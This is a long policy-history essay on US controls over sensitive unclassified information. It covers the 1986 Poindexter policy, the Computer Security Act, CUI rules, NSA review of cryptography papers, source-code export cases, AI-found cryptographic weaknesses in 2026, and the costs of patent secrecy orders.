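On October 29, 1986, John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, issued a definition of sensitive information in *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications* (1986). It covered national security and "other Federal Government interests", including but not limited to economic, financial, industrial, agricultural and technological information. The policy applied to contractors as well as agencies. Each agency's head would decide what was sensitive.

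The table checks three kinds of data against this definition and those in NSDD-145 and the Computer Security Act, which Congress passed the following year.

| | Key words of the definition | Air Force orders for spare parts | Government crop forecasts | Published physics abstracts in a private database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSDD-145 (1984) | "could adversely affect the national security interest" | Covered if their loss could harm security | Covered only if they bear on security | Officials may advise the owner |
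| Poindexter policy (1986) | "national security or other Federal Government interests" | Covered | Covered | Disputed |
| Computer Security Act (1987) | "the national interest or the conduct of Federal programs" | Covered | Covered | The act gives no power to restrict them |

Milton Socolar (1987) of the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, pointed out in *The Computer Security Act of 1987* that the category had grown. In September 1985 the Pentagon assured a House committee that NSDD-145 was solely about national security, but thirteen months later the Poindexter policy extended it to almost any government interest.

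The White House did not announce the policy. Database companies learned of it on November 11, when a Pentagon official, Diane Fountaine, told their trade association that the only question was "where will the controls be applied?" Latham said that "sensitive" was not a new level of classification. Another Pentagon official told Physics Today that the policy affected only the department's own databases and communications links. But the text was much broader, and publishers could not rely on an official's assurance. Physics Today thought the policy was likely to affect the American Institute of Physics' database of abstracts from its own journals.

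### Visits to database companies and libraries

Mead Data Central, which ran Nexis, said that a team from the Air Force, the CIA and the FBI had visited and asked for the names of its subscribers. As recently as May 1986, the company's lawyer had told Schrage that Mead knew of no such inquiries. Mead then dropped the government's main collection of unclassified technical reports from its service, although no one had ordered it to. Its American customers lost access along with the foreign ones.

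FBI agents were also visiting libraries and asking librarians to report users who might be working for hostile countries. The FBI had watched some technical libraries since 1962, but concentrated on the New York area after the 1986 arrest of Gennadiy Zakharov, a Soviet employee of the United Nations. Zakharov had recruited a graduate student to collect unclassified technical information from university libraries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Suit Seeks Data on Library User Probes by FBI*.

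William Sessions, the FBI's director, defended the bureau's library program by saying that people do not visit a technical library to read "Goldilocks and the Three Bears". The Zakharov case shows that Soviet intelligence wanted this technical material. But librarians had no good way to tell a spy from any other reader, and the books stayed on the shelves. The FBI said the program was limited to New York, but the head of a library association told Congress that it was more widespread and that 18 libraries had reported approaches (the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation*, 1988). In an advisory reported by College & Research Libraries News, the American Library Association called the visits an "unwarranted" intrusion on privacy.

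### The hearings and the Computer Security Act

In January 1987 Representatives Jack Brooks and Dan Glickman introduced a bill to make the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, responsible for civilian computer security. The General Accounting Office had examined 25 computer systems at civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable. Only five had at least some physical, technical and administrative safeguards.

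At a hearing on February 26, the bureau's deputy director, Raymond Kammer, called Poindexter's definition "totally inclusionary" and said he could think of no data worth spending money on that it would exclude. Jack Simpson, Mead's president, said that unclassified data underwent no "magical transformation" when someone typed them into a computer. This was a fair objection to labeling individual documents, but it did not address the mosaic argument, which depends on how easily a computer can search many documents at once. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) also records the Pentagon's and NSA's reply that the bill would duplicate work they were already doing well.

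Formally, labeling a file sensitive only required an agency to protect it against unauthorized disclosure and did not settle who could read it. Socolar nevertheless testified that it was "inevitable" that agencies would limit access to files they had labeled. Socolar expected this under the bill as well as NSDD-145, and therefore wanted the bill to protect the Freedom of Information Act explicitly. Socolar also suggested that agencies announce their plans to label a system and invite comment.

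Frank Carlucci, who had replaced Poindexter, rescinded the policy on March 16, according to the House committee, and Howard Baker, Reagan's new chief of staff, told Brooks in a letter the next day. NSDD-145 itself stayed in force. The hearings contributed to the reversal, as did the Iran-contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, which had forced Poindexter out and left the White House open to charges of excessive secrecy. Physics Today's *In rough waters. White House cancels controls on databases* (1987) suggested that the new advisers did not want another fight.

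The *Computer Security Act of 1987* became law on January 8, 1988, and made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for protecting sensitive information in most civilian government computers. The bureau would use the NSA's technical guidelines only where it judged them suitable. The NSA and the Pentagon kept responsibility for classified systems and some military ones.

The act's definition of sensitive information was nearly as broad as Poindexter's, which a witness for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had complained about at the February hearing. Congress left the definition broad but limited what agencies could do with the label. Under Section 8, the act gave them no authority to withhold records requested under the Freedom of Information Act, or to restrict information that was privately owned or in the public domain. An agency could therefore put passwords on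 its crop forecasts but could not cite the act to refuse a request for them. Congress did not adopt Socolar's proposal for public notice.

### From agency labels to CUI

The idea of a sensitive category returned after the attacks of September 11, 2001, this time mainly because of biology. In July 2002, researchers in New York published a paper on how they had assembled a working poliovirus from mail-order pieces of genetic material. Earlier that year the White House had told agencies to check whether they were disclosing information that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The Pentagon had also circulated a draft regulation that would have extended its controls to basic and applied research, according to Shea.

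Agencies created their own labels for unclassified information, such as "For Official Use Only" and "Law Enforcement Sensitive". They eventually had more than 100, with different rules for who could see the information and how to store it. The Congressional Research Service (2003) was already considering a uniform definition.

In November 2010, President Obama issued Executive Order 13556, which replaced the agencies' separate labels for sensitive unclassified information with "controlled unclassified information", or CUI, and put the National Archives in charge. The order set two limits that John Poindexter's 1986 policy on sensitive unclassified information lacked. An agency can use the label only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for the information to be controlled, and it must leave the label off if there is significant doubt about whether it applies.

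The category is still large because many laws and regulations call for controls. It includes export-controlled information and "controlled technical information", which has a military or space application, like the data covered by the 1983 law. The order standardized the labels but did not require agencies to show that each restriction did more good than harm.

### How the rules reach university research

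Results that a university is free to publish are not controlled unclassified information (CUI). But a laboratory doing fundamental research can receive CUI, for instance if the Air Force supplies unpublished engine drawings for comparison. Restrictions can also reach a university when a company that hires it passes on the terms of its own Pentagon contract, or when a contracting officer includes a restrictive clause out of caution.

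The consequences became more serious in November 2025, when the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification rule took effect. Contractors that held CUI already had to meet 110 security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (formerly the National Bureau of Standards). They must now prove that they meet them before they can win a contract, at first mostly through self-assessment and later more often through an outside assessor. The rule applies through procurement contracts, so an ordinary research grant does not trigger it. COGR reported the final rule in September 2025.

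Suppose the Navy offers a university a contract to study how cracks spread in a titanium alloy, and the contract includes the Pentagon's standard "Disclosure of Information" clause. The clause forbids the university to release unclassified information about the project without the contracting officer's written approval. This restriction doesn't apply if the officer determines in writing that the project is fundamental research and involves no controlled defense information. A university that gets this determination before signing can publish freely.

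If the university signs without it, the Navy can decide whether each paper is published. Shea explains that research loses its exemption from EAR and ITAR when a sponsor reviews the results for sensitive information. The university must then check whether the alloy data are on a control list and, if so, whether a foreign student in the laboratory needs a license. The Navy may also designate the data as CUI, which would require the group to move them to a computer system that meets the security requirements.

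Other federal agencies do not have a common contract clause for CUI. In January 2025 the government proposed one, which would require an agency to list on a standard form any CUI it expected a contractor to handle. Contractors would have eight hours to report a suspected breach. The form could help universities by requiring officials to identify controlled information before anyone signs the contract. The rule was still a proposal in September 2025, when COGR listed a broader rewrite of the federal contracting regulations as ongoing.

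## Reviewing papers before publication in cryptography

Cryptographers are the main example of American researchers who worked outside government secrecy but agreed to let officials read their papers before publication. Under a system proposed in 1981, the NSA could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. The agreement followed several years of conflict in which officials, and one NSA employee acting alone, invoked export rules, patent secrecy and control of research grants.

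Until the 1970s the NSA had cryptography mostly to itself. With an ordinary cipher, the sender and receiver need the same secret key, so they first have to share it safely. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which each person has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to them and a mathematically related private key that only they can use to read those messages. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical method, now called RSA after their initials, that let people who had never met communicate secretly without any help from a government.

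The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break, or would notice the flaws in the ones they already had. It also feared that published discoveries could weaken American encoding equipment, which stayed in use for decades. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, some of this equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing replacements to last through 2030. But too much secrecy about encryption could leave American banks and businesses exposed to fraud and foreign sabotage.

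### The letter, the secrecy order and the grants

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was preparing for a symposium at Cornell University that included papers on new cryptographic methods. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn that the authors and the institute could face prosecution under the arms-export law. Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency disavowed the letter, and a Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

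The warning had a legal basis. ITAR covered any unclassified information that someone could use to design or make an item on the official arms list, which included cryptographic devices. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) explained that a willful violation carried up to two years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Hellman later recalled a Stanford lawyer saying that the university would defend him but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The symposium went ahead and nobody was prosecuted. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would defend them in court.

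In a May 1978 memorandum to the president's science adviser, the Justice Department concluded that using ITAR to stop private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. The memorandum did not bind other agencies, and the State Department left the rules in place.

By then the government had also used the Invention Secrecy Act. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by one of its professors, George Davida. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to tell no one but federal agents how it worked, or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office gave no reason or end date and did not say how to appeal. Davida and the university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government rescinded the order in June 1978. That October it lifted a similar order on a cheap voice scrambler that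 three Seattle engineers had hoped to sell.

The dispute over grants lasted longer. In 1975 the NSA tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research, claiming that only the NSA had the authority to do so. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for the claim. Two years later the foundation agreed to show the NSA the cryptography proposals it received, but said it would ignore any objection that came without reasons.

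In the summer of 1980 the NSA objected to proposals that Adleman and Rivest had sent to the National Science Foundation, and offered to consider funding them itself. Adleman feared that NSA money would lead to classification. The White House settled the matter by letting both agencies fund the field. The foundation then gave Adleman a grant that required him to let it review any results that might need classification, and to delay publication for up to 60 days during the review. MIT refused the same clause for Rivest's grant, considering it unnecessary because the university already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest got the money in September 1981, after MIT and the foundation agreed on different wording.

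### What the study group proposed

Admiral Inman, then the NSA's director, made the agency's case in a public speech in 1979. He said some people thought the government had too much power over private cryptography, but "my concern is that the government has too little" (quoted in *Regulating Contested Reality*, Technology's Stories). He wanted a law unless someone found another solution. Under the NSA's proposals, publishing certain cryptographic work without a license would have been a crime.

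At Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no clearances and could not judge for themselves how much secrecy the country needed. They also thought that researchers would cooperate more readily if they had a choice. They proposed a trial of the following procedure:

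1. The NSA consults the relevant technical societies, decides which subjects to cover, and invites authors to send in manuscripts on them.
2. An author who agrees sends the manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA replies promptly. It can ask the author to change or delete passages or to delay publication, and it explains its reasons as far as it can.
4. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two members and the president's science adviser appoints three.
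5. The author and the journal can publish anyway, whatever the NSA or the committee advises.

The procedure resembled the 60-day review that the Corson panel later suggested for gray-area contracts, but it also covered research that the government had not paid for, where an author who ignored the NSA had no contract to lose. But the government still had the export rules and secrecy orders, and the NSA had made its view of ITAR clear to the study group.

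Davida was the group's only dissenting member. He opposed any restraint and argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research in cryptography from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also expected a voluntary system to lead to a compulsory one, since the NSA could cite the group's report as proof that even academics accepted the need for control. An NSF advisory committee also objected, calling the plan a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's job of supporting basic research, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*.

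### How much the NSA changed

By the time of the Corson report in 1982, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It thought two had implications for national security, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. By 1984 researchers had submitted about 200 papers. The agency said it had challenged nine, and that authors had modified six of those and withdrawn three.

Pierce nevertheless called the system a failure that researchers had "all but officially ignored", quoting a 1982 book about the agency. The number of submissions makes this doubtful. Wallerstein put the field's total output at fewer than 100 papers a year, so 200 submissions by 1984 would be a substantial share of it, even allowing for rapid growth. Some researchers did stay out, and one turned down an NSF grant for fear of NSA control.

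The trial was meant to last two years but was still running in 1994, when the ACM, a professional society for computer scientists, published a report on encryption policy (ACM 1994). The report found that the NSA had made few requests, mostly for minor changes, although some authors had agreed not to publish. It found no long-term chilling effect on research. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reached the same conclusion, but it relied on the ACM report for this, so it adds little independent support.

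Researchers had several reasons to tolerate the system. It didn't delay them much, because journals reviewed the papers at the same time. The NSA rarely asked for anything, and authors could refuse when it did. Its reviewers also knew the subject extremely well. In the 1970s the agency had suggested changes to an IBM cipher that was about to become a federal standard, and outsiders suspected sabotage. Some of those changes were later found to strengthen the cipher against a form of attack that few people outside the agency knew about at the time, though the 56-bit key was much shorter than the one in IBM's original design.

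The NSA also seems to have helped researchers at least once. Three Israeli computer scientists, including Shamir, had devised a way for people to prove their identity without revealing any of the secret information that proved it. They presented the method at conferences and applied for an American patent. The government responded with a secrecy order, although the work was already public. Landau (1988) reported that the NSA apparently stepped in to get the order lifted, and Shamir thanked the agency for being "extremely helpful behind the scenes". The NSA had good reason to oppose such an order because it wanted researchers to keep sending it their papers.

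It is much harder to say whether review protected any secrets, because nobody outside the government can judge what was in the three withdrawn papers. They may have contained something important, and a few well-chosen deletions could have justified the whole system. But the discoveries that most threatened the NSA's position, public-key cryptography and RSA, were in print before the system began, and foreign researchers could publish elsewhere. The NSA was not fully satisfied, and worried most that a "blockbuster" paper might become public while the agency and the journal were both still reading it.

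The system probably gave the NSA early notice of new research and a working relationship with the people doing it, and placed little burden on either side. Davida feared that review would become compulsory, but it did not in the first 15 years.

### Why other fields were unlikely to copy it

The National Academies panel concluded that cryptography's review arrangement was unlikely to work in most other fields, though it suggested trying it where the right conditions existed. Wallerstein listed three such conditions. First, cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another. Second, one agency, the NSA, had the main interest in the subject and used cryptography every day, so it could tell which papers mattered. Third, very few papers caused a problem.

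Semiconductor research in 1982 met none of these conditions. Thousands of people worked on chips in universities and companies. No agency had chipmaking as its main work, and none could say with much confidence which papers would help a Soviet factory.

Earlier attempts suggest that voluntary secrecy also requires the government to ask for something specific. Pierce described three such attempts. Press censorship in the First World War was largely ineffective because publications outside the system printed the information anyway. In 1954 the Commerce Department asked businesses to stop sending unclassified "strategic" data abroad, and they mostly ignored the request. In the Second World War, the Office of Censorship issued a narrow code that named the kinds of military information to leave out, and compliance was generally good.

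### Publishing code instead of papers

By the 1990s the dispute had moved from papers to software. Encryption programs that used keys longer than 40 bits generally needed an arms-export license from the State Department, and the NSA advised on the applications. In written answers printed in Abernathy's *The NSA Papers* (1992), the agency said it consistently approved more than 90 percent of the applications the State Department sent it. That figure excludes products that companies weakened beforehand or never tried to export.

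Source code, the text of a program as a programmer writes it, was an awkward case because cryptographers read it as they would a proof, but a computer can also turn it into a working cipher. Three people sued over whether the government could require a license to publish it.

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about a cryptography textbook with printed source code. The department said that anyone could export the book, but that a floppy disk with the same code was a munition. A federal district judge in Washington upheld the decision in 1996. The appeals court sent the case back without ruling on the constitutional question because the rules had since changed.

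Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The government eventually agreed that he could publish the paper freely but still required a license for the code. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a ban on speech before it takes place) because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no proper review by a court. The judges stressed that their decision was narrow and did not make all software protected speech. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place.

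Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government could still regulate what the code does if it had a strong enough reason. The court did not decide whether the export rules met that test. It sent the case back for the lower court to consider under newly revised rules.

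Junger's case is therefore the only one of the three with an appeals court ruling that still stands. The court held that source code is speech but did not decide when the government may restrict it. The Supreme Court never took up the question. None of the cases concerned classified information or a voluntary request like the NSA's, and the government's main defeat was over the procedure for granting licenses. A law with clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt access to a judge might have survived.

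The government loosened the rules before the courts could settle the matter. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the arms list to the Commerce Department's rules. In January 2000 the department let companies export encryption of any strength to most private buyers after a single technical review. People could post publicly available source code online without a license as long as they notified the government. Officials learned about new work as it came out, as they had under the 1981 procedure, but notification was now a legal requirement and they had no regular opportunity to ask for changes first.

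### Two disclosures in 2026

AI systems have since begun to find weaknesses in well-studied cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic on July 28, 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard designed to resist forgery by quantum computers. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a way to halve HAWK's effective key strength. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in old RSA systems that use 1024-bit keys. One lets an attacker get around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking such keys in bulk.

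It is unclear whether the NSA or any other agency reviewed either result before the companies announced it. There was little reason to withhold the HAWK result, because nobody had deployed the scheme and experts had spent two years looking for this kind of flaw to keep the government from adopting a weak standard. The RSA results are a harder case, because anyone still relying on 1024-bit keys needs time to replace them. Under the 1981 procedure, the NSA would have seen the results early, but the operators of those systems would have learned nothing until publication.

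The conditions Wallerstein listed are also disappearing in cryptography. The attack on HAWK took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, so a government that wanted to see such results first could no longer rely on knowing the few dozen people likely to produce them.

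## Keeping inventions secret through patent orders

An inventor who has applied for a patent must obey a secrecy order, whereas cryptographers could refuse the NSA's requests to change a paper. The government can impose an order even on an invention made privately and with private money, as it did for a few months with George Davida's encryption device. Secrecy orders have given economists a rare way to measure the harm of secrecy, because the patent office receives many similar inventions, keeps a few secret and publishes the rest.

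An inventor who gets a patent has to publish a description that would let a skilled person make and use the invention. Foreign engineers can read it too. Keller (2026) called patent filings the world's largest open-source intelligence database in *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*. Congress let the patent office order inventions kept secret during the First World War and again from 1940. According to Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, by 1951 the United States was about to sign a peace treaty with Japan that would have ended the wartime orders. The Invention Secrecy Act of that year made the power permanent.

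### From the application to the order

If an engineer at a small company with no government contracts applies to patent a paint that absorbs radar waves, patent office staff compare the application with a list of sensitive technologies. The latest list that the government has released in readable form, from 1971, includes chemical warfare agents, but also solar cells and inflatable boats. Officials blacked out almost all of the 2009 edition, so the engineer cannot check it for radar paint. Britain released a similar list in 2008 with few deletions, which made Nestor doubt that the American one needed so many.

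If the paint seems sensitive, the office shows the application to the Defense Department and other agencies the president has designated. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, if an agency concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the commissioner of patents must issue the order. Nobody has to consider whether an adversary could get the same paint elsewhere, as the Corson panel's fourth criterion would have required, or how much secrecy would cost the company.

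There are three kinds of secrecy order. The mildest forbids unlicensed exports but lets a company disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes. A stricter one requires the application to be handled like any other classified document. According to a patent office notice in the Federal Register (2025), a "general" order covers cases that fit neither, including those from agencies outside the Defense Department.

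An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely by finding each time that the national interest still requires secrecy. Orders in force during a war or a declared national emergency continue until after it ends. Examiners can usually keep assessing whether the invention qualifies for a patent, but the office will not grant one while the order is in force.

The act also stops inventors from avoiding an order by filing abroad. Under the U.S. Code, someone who makes an invention in the United States needs a license to apply for a foreign patent until six months after applying at home. Once an order is in force, the inventor needs permission to file abroad, although allies such as Britain can accept some secret applications under reciprocal agreements. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent and any right to compensation, and face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

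### Appeals and compensation

The engineer can ask the patent office to lift the order and, if it refuses, appeal to the secretary of commerce. Nestor thinks an appeal is unlikely to succeed, because applicants may not know why officials ordered their invention kept secret.

Once the examiners find the paint otherwise patentable, the company can also claim compensation from the agency for damage caused by the secrecy and for any use the government makes of the paint. If they cannot agree on a sum, the agency can pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the company can sue for more. Alternatively, the company can wait until the government lifts the order and grants the patent, then go straight to court.

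Either way, the company would have to prove what it lost on a product it may never have been allowed to show a customer. A House committee found in 1980 that the right to compensation "appears more illusory than real". A federal appeals court decided in *Halpern v. United States* (1958) that a judge could hear such a claim behind closed doors if there was no serious risk of revealing military secrets. But the government can have evidence excluded, or a whole case dismissed, by arguing that a trial would expose state secrets.

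Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic applied in 2007 for a patent on a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. They sued the Air Force in 2014 over the resulting secrecy order and settled in December 2015 for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. They had also argued that the order violated their freedom of speech, but the court would not hear that claim because the government had already lifted the order and the injury was in the past. Nestor pointed out that they could not speak freely about the invention while the order was in force. The only other relevant free-speech case Nestor found was brought by a plaintiff who could not identify any secrecy order. The constitutional question remains open, although Nestor thinks the act as a whole may well survive because some inventions pose a real danger.

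### How many orders are in force

The patent office's counts for the years below appear in Federation of American Scientists (2013), Federation of American Scientists (2017) and, for 2020–2024, the Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The 2025 figures come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web article that has evidently been updated since its date, and *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law. Both are weaker sources, but their figures fit the official total for 2024 exactly.

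| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Lifted | New orders on private inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5,445 | 139 | 21 | 21 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The number of secrecy orders in force fell after the Cold War, from 5,909 in 1993 to 4,915 in 2005, and has since risen past its 1993 level, mostly because agencies keep renewing old orders. From 2020 through 2025 they imposed 776 orders and lifted only 111, so the annual review rarely seems to end an order. In 2018 the patent office had no record of a patent on any invention released from secrecy that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018).

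The last column counts "John Doe" orders, which cover inventions in which the government has no property interest. There were 53 in 2007, but the average since 2020 has been fewer than 20 a year. All 356 new orders in 2024 were on inventions with some government connection. The Navy requested 168 and the Air Force 113, both far more than in 2023. The published figures do not include a reason for the increases.

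Most inventors will never encounter the act. The patent office made roughly one in 4,700 new applications secret in fiscal year 2025, based on the total of about 475,000 given by its director, Squires (2026). Administering the act also takes few staff, "only a few dozen" of some 10,000 employees, according to a former commissioner's court declaration reported in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025).

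### Firms and inventions in the Second World War

The government used secrecy orders much more heavily during the Second World War, when it issued about 11,200, or roughly one for every 25 patents filed. It lifted nearly all of them together on November 30, 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this release to study the effects of secrecy. Archival lists identified 8,475 of the secret applications, and 6,353 of these had become patents by 1979. Gross left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret after the war.

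Reviewers picked out important inventions to keep secret, and later patents cited these more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. Simply comparing secret patents with open ones would therefore be misleading, so Gross compared inventions kept secret for a long time with those kept secret briefly. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in the spring of 1945 for only a few months. For each filing year, Gross measured the gap between secret patents and open ones in the same technical class, then looked at how that gap changed over the war. As a check, Gross repeated the calculation for 13,131 patents that reviewers had considered but left open.

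Long secrecy reduced later work on inventions from companies and people without OSRD contracts. Among these inventions, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive at least one later citation than those filed in 1940, relative to their contemporaries. The patents that reviewers left open showed no such pattern. Neither did contractors' secret patents, perhaps because OSRD contractors could get permission to share inventions, especially with military suppliers. This fits the Soviet evidence that secrecy does less harm when people inside a program can talk to one another.

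Gross also followed companies that had patented before the war and received at least one secrecy order during it. Gross estimates that a company whose wartime filings in a technology were all made secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that technology in 1946–1950 than a company with almost none made secret. The gap was still 25 points in 1956–1960. For small companies, those with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the 1946–1950 gap was 67 points, while large companies showed no clear effect. These figures compare companies at opposite extremes, so the change in patenting would have been much smaller for a company with one secret patent among dozens.

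Sales of the secret inventions also stopped, at least at the chemical company Du Pont. Gross searched five of its product catalogs for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. A typical catalog contained about 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents, but the 1944 and 1946 catalogs contained almost none of the terms from secret patents. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

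The results have two weaknesses. The patent office did not print citations until 1947, so the data omit follow-on inventions patented before then. Reviewers may also have changed their standards, since they ordered secrecy for about 25 percent of the applications they reviewed in 1941 and 40 percent in 1945. If they had become less selective, though, the later secret patents would have been less important, and Gross would have underestimated the harm.

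A company that stopped patenting could still have been inventing in secret. Gross thinks this is less likely because large companies would then have reacted most, and they did not. Either way, the country's total loss may have been small, since the fields with the most orders, such as radar and synthetic rubber, grew quickly both before and after the war.

### Orders under the 1951 act

In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) studied peacetime secrecy orders, which avoids some of the problems of studying wartime ones. They found 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been secret until the government lifted their orders, and excluded 421 that had foreign owners.

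Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the researchers studied the earlier patents that each secret application had cited. Suppose a radar paint improves on a patented ceramic coating. If the paint becomes public, engineers can see a new use for the coating and build on both, but the coating may attract less new work if the paint stays secret. The researchers compared these earlier patents with others that ordinary applications had cited, matching them by technical class, filing year, American or foreign ownership, and number of citations up to the date of the secrecy order.

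The main sample had 505 earlier patents connected to inventions that stayed secret for more than three years, and 1,244 comparison patents. While the secrecy order lasted, the first group received about 1.35 fewer citations per patent, a reduction equal to 41 percent of the whole sample's average of 3.31. The reduction was 45 percent when the five years after release were included, so researchers did not catch up once they could read the secret patent. A statistical model better suited to small counts gave lower figures of 29 and 33 percent.

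Two checks make it more likely that secrecy caused the drop. Orders lasting less than a year had no detectable effect, as expected, because patents at the time stayed unpublished until the office granted them, which usually took more than a year. There were also fewer later patents with similar text, so the result does not depend only on citations.

Matching cannot rule out hidden differences between the inventions that officials chose and those they did not. The sample also leaves out the thousands of inventions that were still secret, which may be the most sensitive. Some of the missing follow-on inventions could have been secret themselves, or companies could have kept them out of the patent system. But citations also fell in technical classes that had received no secrecy orders and among companies that did no research for the Pentagon. These companies had less reason to expect an order.

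The 41 percent decline applies only to inventions that followed from particular earlier patents. Some of the engineers probably worked on something else instead, so the field as a whole did not necessarily lose two-fifths of its inventions.

### Setting the costs against the benefit

The clearest harm in both studies is the loss of follow-on inventions, which both described as a lost generation. Gross found the largest gap in citations from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and little difference later. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found that the loss outlasted the order by at least five years. Neither study measured duplicated work, such as a second company spending years on the same radar paint.

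A company under a secrecy order can also lose its foreign patent rights. During the war, Britain threatened to take away National Cash Register's patent rights unless the company pursued an application there, which the American order forbade. Gross notes that some companies may benefit from secrecy, because an established company can keep selling its old product while a rival's improvement stays hidden.

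Much less is known about the benefit. The best evidence comes from Gross, who took 1,143 new words and word stems from the titles of wartime patents and traced them through other patents and Google's scanned books. Words from secret patents became markedly more common only from 1945, when the orders ended, which suggests that the inventions had stayed out of public view. But the government was also classifying radar and other military research, so this secrecy cannot be credited to the orders alone. The word counts also cannot show whether Germany or Japan would have used the inventions, or already had them.

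De Rassenfosse and colleagues treated the fall in citations as evidence both that the act works and that it does harm. An order that stops American engineers from building on an invention probably stops some foreign ones too. But the researchers did not count foreign citations, so the study cannot show which side lost more. To find out, someone would have to trace what an adversary did without the invention, which is even harder than tracing the effects of leaks, as the Corson panel wanted.

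An order also does little good if the invention is already public. American law lets inventors describe their work publicly and still apply for a patent within a year. Nestor argues that changes to patent law in 2013 widened the exceptions for earlier disclosures, especially abroad, and so weakened the act. If an engineer presented the radar paint at a conference in March and applied for a patent in October, the Air Force would have little left to keep secret.

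### Computing, AI and trade secrets

Of 725 formerly secret patents that de Rassenfosse and colleagues sorted by technology, 18 were in the class for computers and data processing. Officials have not disclosed whether any secrecy order covers an AI invention. The published counts give the agency and the type of order but not the technology, and the part of the 2009 screening list that might mention AI is blacked out. The Navy and Air Force now request so many orders that some probably involve AI for weapons or sensors. Most of those would cover inventions by government employees or contractors.

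The act gives the government little control over a frontier AI laboratory because the laboratory can choose not to apply for a patent. If it finds a cheaper way to train a model and keeps the method as a trade secret, officials will not screen the method and cannot issue a secrecy order. The act would not stop the laboratory from later publishing the method or sharing it with a business partner, though export rules might. A patent would also be of limited use, since rivals train their models in private and the laboratory could rarely prove that they had copied the method. Even if the laboratory did apply, its application could describe the method without including the model's weights, which a thief would probably want more.

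It is hard to tell from patent counts how much AI companies are keeping secret. In *How trade secrets, green tech, and Asia's rise redrew the 2024 USPTO patent map*, Buntz (2025) suggested that trade secrecy might explain why AI patents had grown less than expected. But the head of IFI Claims, a patent data company, attributed a fall in machine-learning patents to many being reclassified under broader AI categories.

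Using secrecy orders more aggressively could make companies avoid patents. In 2012, after the House of Representatives raised the idea, the patent office asked for comments on extending the orders to inventions important to the country's "economic security". Industry and lawyers' groups replied that this would discourage research or drive it out of the patent system. In August 1945, according to Gross, officials discussing whether to keep secrecy orders in peacetime also feared that inventors would hide their work rather than patent it.

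## Deciding which foreign nationals may have access

Under the deemed-export rule, a company may need a license before it explains an invention to a foreign employee, even if it keeps the invention as a trade secret and so never has to show it to the patent office. The license requirement depends on the employee's citizenship, whereas the Pentagon's recent bans on listed collaborators depend on the collaborator's institution.

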